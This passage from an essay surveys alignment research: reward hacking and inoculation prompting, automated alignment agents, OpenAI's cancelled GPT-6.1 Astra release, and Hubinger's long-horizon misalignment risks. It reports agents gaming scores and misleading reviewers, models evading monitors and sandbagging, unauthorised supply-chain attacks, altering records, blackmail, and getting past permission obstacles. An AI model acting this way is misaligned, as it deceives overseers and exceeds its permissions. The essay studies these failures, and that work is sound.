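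The study used one model, one environment and a small adapter in place of full training, and its corpus was tiny compared with pretraining data. Other attempts have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute found that a "please hack" prompt produced the highest average misalignment of the prompts they tried, though they said low rates and wide error bars made this hard to interpret. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that their models learned to hack consistently but became misaligned only in some runs and tests. The models trained for that paper also hacked without egregious misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misalignment until some feature of the context triggers it.

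People who want to align agents can cite Jose and Stastny, who found that two sentences of context removed most of the harm even when the model was still rewarded for cheating. If context determines what a model learns from cheating, developers can give it a decent character without perfect rewards. Fixing the environment also worked when developers had found the loopholes.

Supporters of non-agentic systems can cite the experiment because ordinary outcome rewards made the model willing to blackmail and frame people, which nobody had rewarded. The inoculated model still cheated in training. The permission has to cover whatever the model exploits, and developers may not think to mention a flaw they don't know about. Jose and Stastny note that the permission can also make models learn hacks faster. The experiment therefore supports inoculation more as a backup to sound environments than as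 a substitute for them.

### Using agents to align agents

Hubinger and colleagues once hoped that predictors would write the research needed to align later systems. Agents have now begun to do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten problems in small open models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking.

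For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier results, propose a training method and write a short paper on it before seeing any scores. A monitor checked the code, and the agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. Each of several benchmarks measured the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closed, and the main score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another would score 40%, and failing to improve on just one benchmark would bring the score to zero.

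Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best-scoring methods improved behaviour on all ten problems, including on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the 28 human researchers could not refine the ideas they submitted, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' result is still impressive given that they cost about $4 an hour.

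Some losses in capability were hard to detect, because a method passed the capability check unless it made a model clearly worse. The tests were small enough that a drop of around 10 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten problems, and the remedy for reward hacking also lowered scores on the GSM8K word problems by 10 points.

In a test closer to a company's real work, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best method, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% in the automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, the team didn't test whether any of these improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which matters most for agents.

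Chen and colleagues also confirmed that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most cases the agent reran the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of these produced a method that the team reported. In an earlier project on supervising stronger models with weaker ones, Anthropic found that its automated researchers gamed the score in unexpected ways.

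This approach selects alignment methods by their results, so it can repeat the original problem. A method that made a model look honest to the auditor would score as well as one that made it honest. Hidden benchmarks help only with failures that someone can already measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation will skew an agent's mistakes towards those that human reviewers are least likely to notice, and that agents with shared weights and training will tend to make the same mistakes. Five independent reviewers who each miss an error 20% of the time will all miss it about once in 3,000 cases, but five copies that always make the same mistake will all miss it one time in five.

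### How well current agents behave

Astra is the best evidence that a more capable agent can also behave better. It committed fewer serious violations than its predecessor in OpenAI's simulations, and OpenAI credits changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. It was also more resistant to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and less likely to make unauthorised purchases or destroy data.

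Test results were mixed. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in the AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others will install. Anthropic has documented subtler failures by agents in simulated workplaces, including altering records, hiding a change to code and mislabelling a transcript. It has also reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests.

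The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was a setback. OpenAI cancelled its planned October release because the model overreached and was dishonest. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that there is always a trade-off in safety and alignment.

The trade-off was with persistence, as the model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a difficult task is finished. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but some obstacles are deliberate restrictions. If an agent can't open a file, it may need to try another program or it may lack permission, and rewarding it for finishing the task encourages it to get past both kinds of obstacle. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI would investigate what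 caused the regression.

The cancellation shows that a company's tests can reveal that a model is worse and that the company will sometimes act on the results. It also shows that Astra's improvement didn't automatically carry over to its successor, which came from the same developer within weeks. But OpenAI found these faults only because the model showed them in testing.

### Better optimisers and imperfect rewards

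Bengio objects that the problem grows with capability. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding ways to earn reward, so he expects misbehaviour to become more severe unless developers change their training principles.

A model that searches better can find as many flaws in its training environments as a weaker model did, even after developers have fixed most of them. Suppose a set of environments has 50 flaws, and a model has a one-in-a-million chance of finding each one in any given attempt. Over 100,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of finding each flaw, so it finds around five in all. Developers then repair 45 of the flaws and train a model that is 100 times as likely to find each one per attempt. Over the same number of attempts, the new model will almost certainly find all five that remain, and these are probably the ones that people find hardest to spot.

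One answer is inoculation, which is meant to keep flaws in the reward from damaging the agent's character, even when it finds more exploits. Replications have been mixed, so this answer is promising but not yet dependable. Another is that stronger models also help developers, because they can search for flaws before training begins and can test many remedies, as Chen and colleagues' agents did. This helps most with flaws that a program or a benchmark can measure.

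A third reply is that the pressure may be weak. In a comment under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a reader argues that reinforcement learning selects only slightly for harmful long-term goals, and that overcoming a model's initial benign tendencies would take a great deal of selection. The reader adds that today's systems show that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimisation. Astra fits this reply better than it fits Bengio's forecast. But whether the reply holds depends on the amount and kind of reinforcement learning, and both are changing.

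### What today's evidence says about long-horizon training

Hubinger's assessment is mainly about this change. At the start of 2024, he had estimated the chance that each of three routes to misalignment would be catastrophic:

| Route | Estimate in early 2024 | Hubinger's view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone produces a misaligned model | 5–10% | Lowered to 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning selects a misaligned character | 10–15% | Developers have met only an easy version |
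| Heavy outcome training on long-horizon tasks produces a misaligned agent | 20–25% | Still the greatest concern, and hardly encountered yet |

He calls the bad characters seen so far easy because people could recognise them. Those characters wrote their intentions in the chain of thought and misbehaved openly in invented scenarios. He expects bad characters to become harder to recognise as models improve. A weak model can try to act like a superintelligent AI, but it does so badly, so training rewards more ordinary characters. A stronger model can play the part well enough to earn reward, and a misaligned version of that character would be much better at hiding.

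The long-horizon route doesn't require a character from the training text. Hubinger argues that a task such as running a business for profit directly rewards gathering resources and influence. With enough training on such tasks, a model could become a coherent agent with goals of its own. Most such goals would lead to deceptive alignment, and outcome training would then no longer tend to improve the model's goals.

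If he is right, good behaviour after modest amounts of reinforcement learning is little evidence that this route will work, because such training mostly brings out characters that the base model already had. Jan Leike, also of Anthropic, makes a similar point about supervision. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he says alignment is still "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman. Dalrymple, another researcher interviewed there, is more optimistic, partly because current models are more aligned than he anticipated, but his range for existential risk still starts at 5%.

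Some of Hubinger's assessment is now out of date. He wrote that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing their work directly. Since then, OpenAI has reported that Astra, when instructed to evade monitoring, can deliberately underperform in tests undetected and can sometimes get sabotage past the monitors. Developers have also trained models for longer tasks, and one OpenAI model failed in internal use in ways that the company's tests had missed. The longer tasks are still far from running a company for years, and neither case shows that a model had a lasting goal of its own.

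Hubinger proposes creating the problem on purpose in smaller models by training them on long-horizon tasks that reward gaining resources. Researchers would then see whether misaligned goals appear and which training methods prevent them. Since they would have built in the misalignment, they could check whether a method had removed it. Researchers have tested inoculation prompting this way for reward hacking. No comparable result yet exists for an agent that has learned to pursue power over a long period, so developers who extend training to long-horizon tasks now would be relying on methods tested only on shorter ones.
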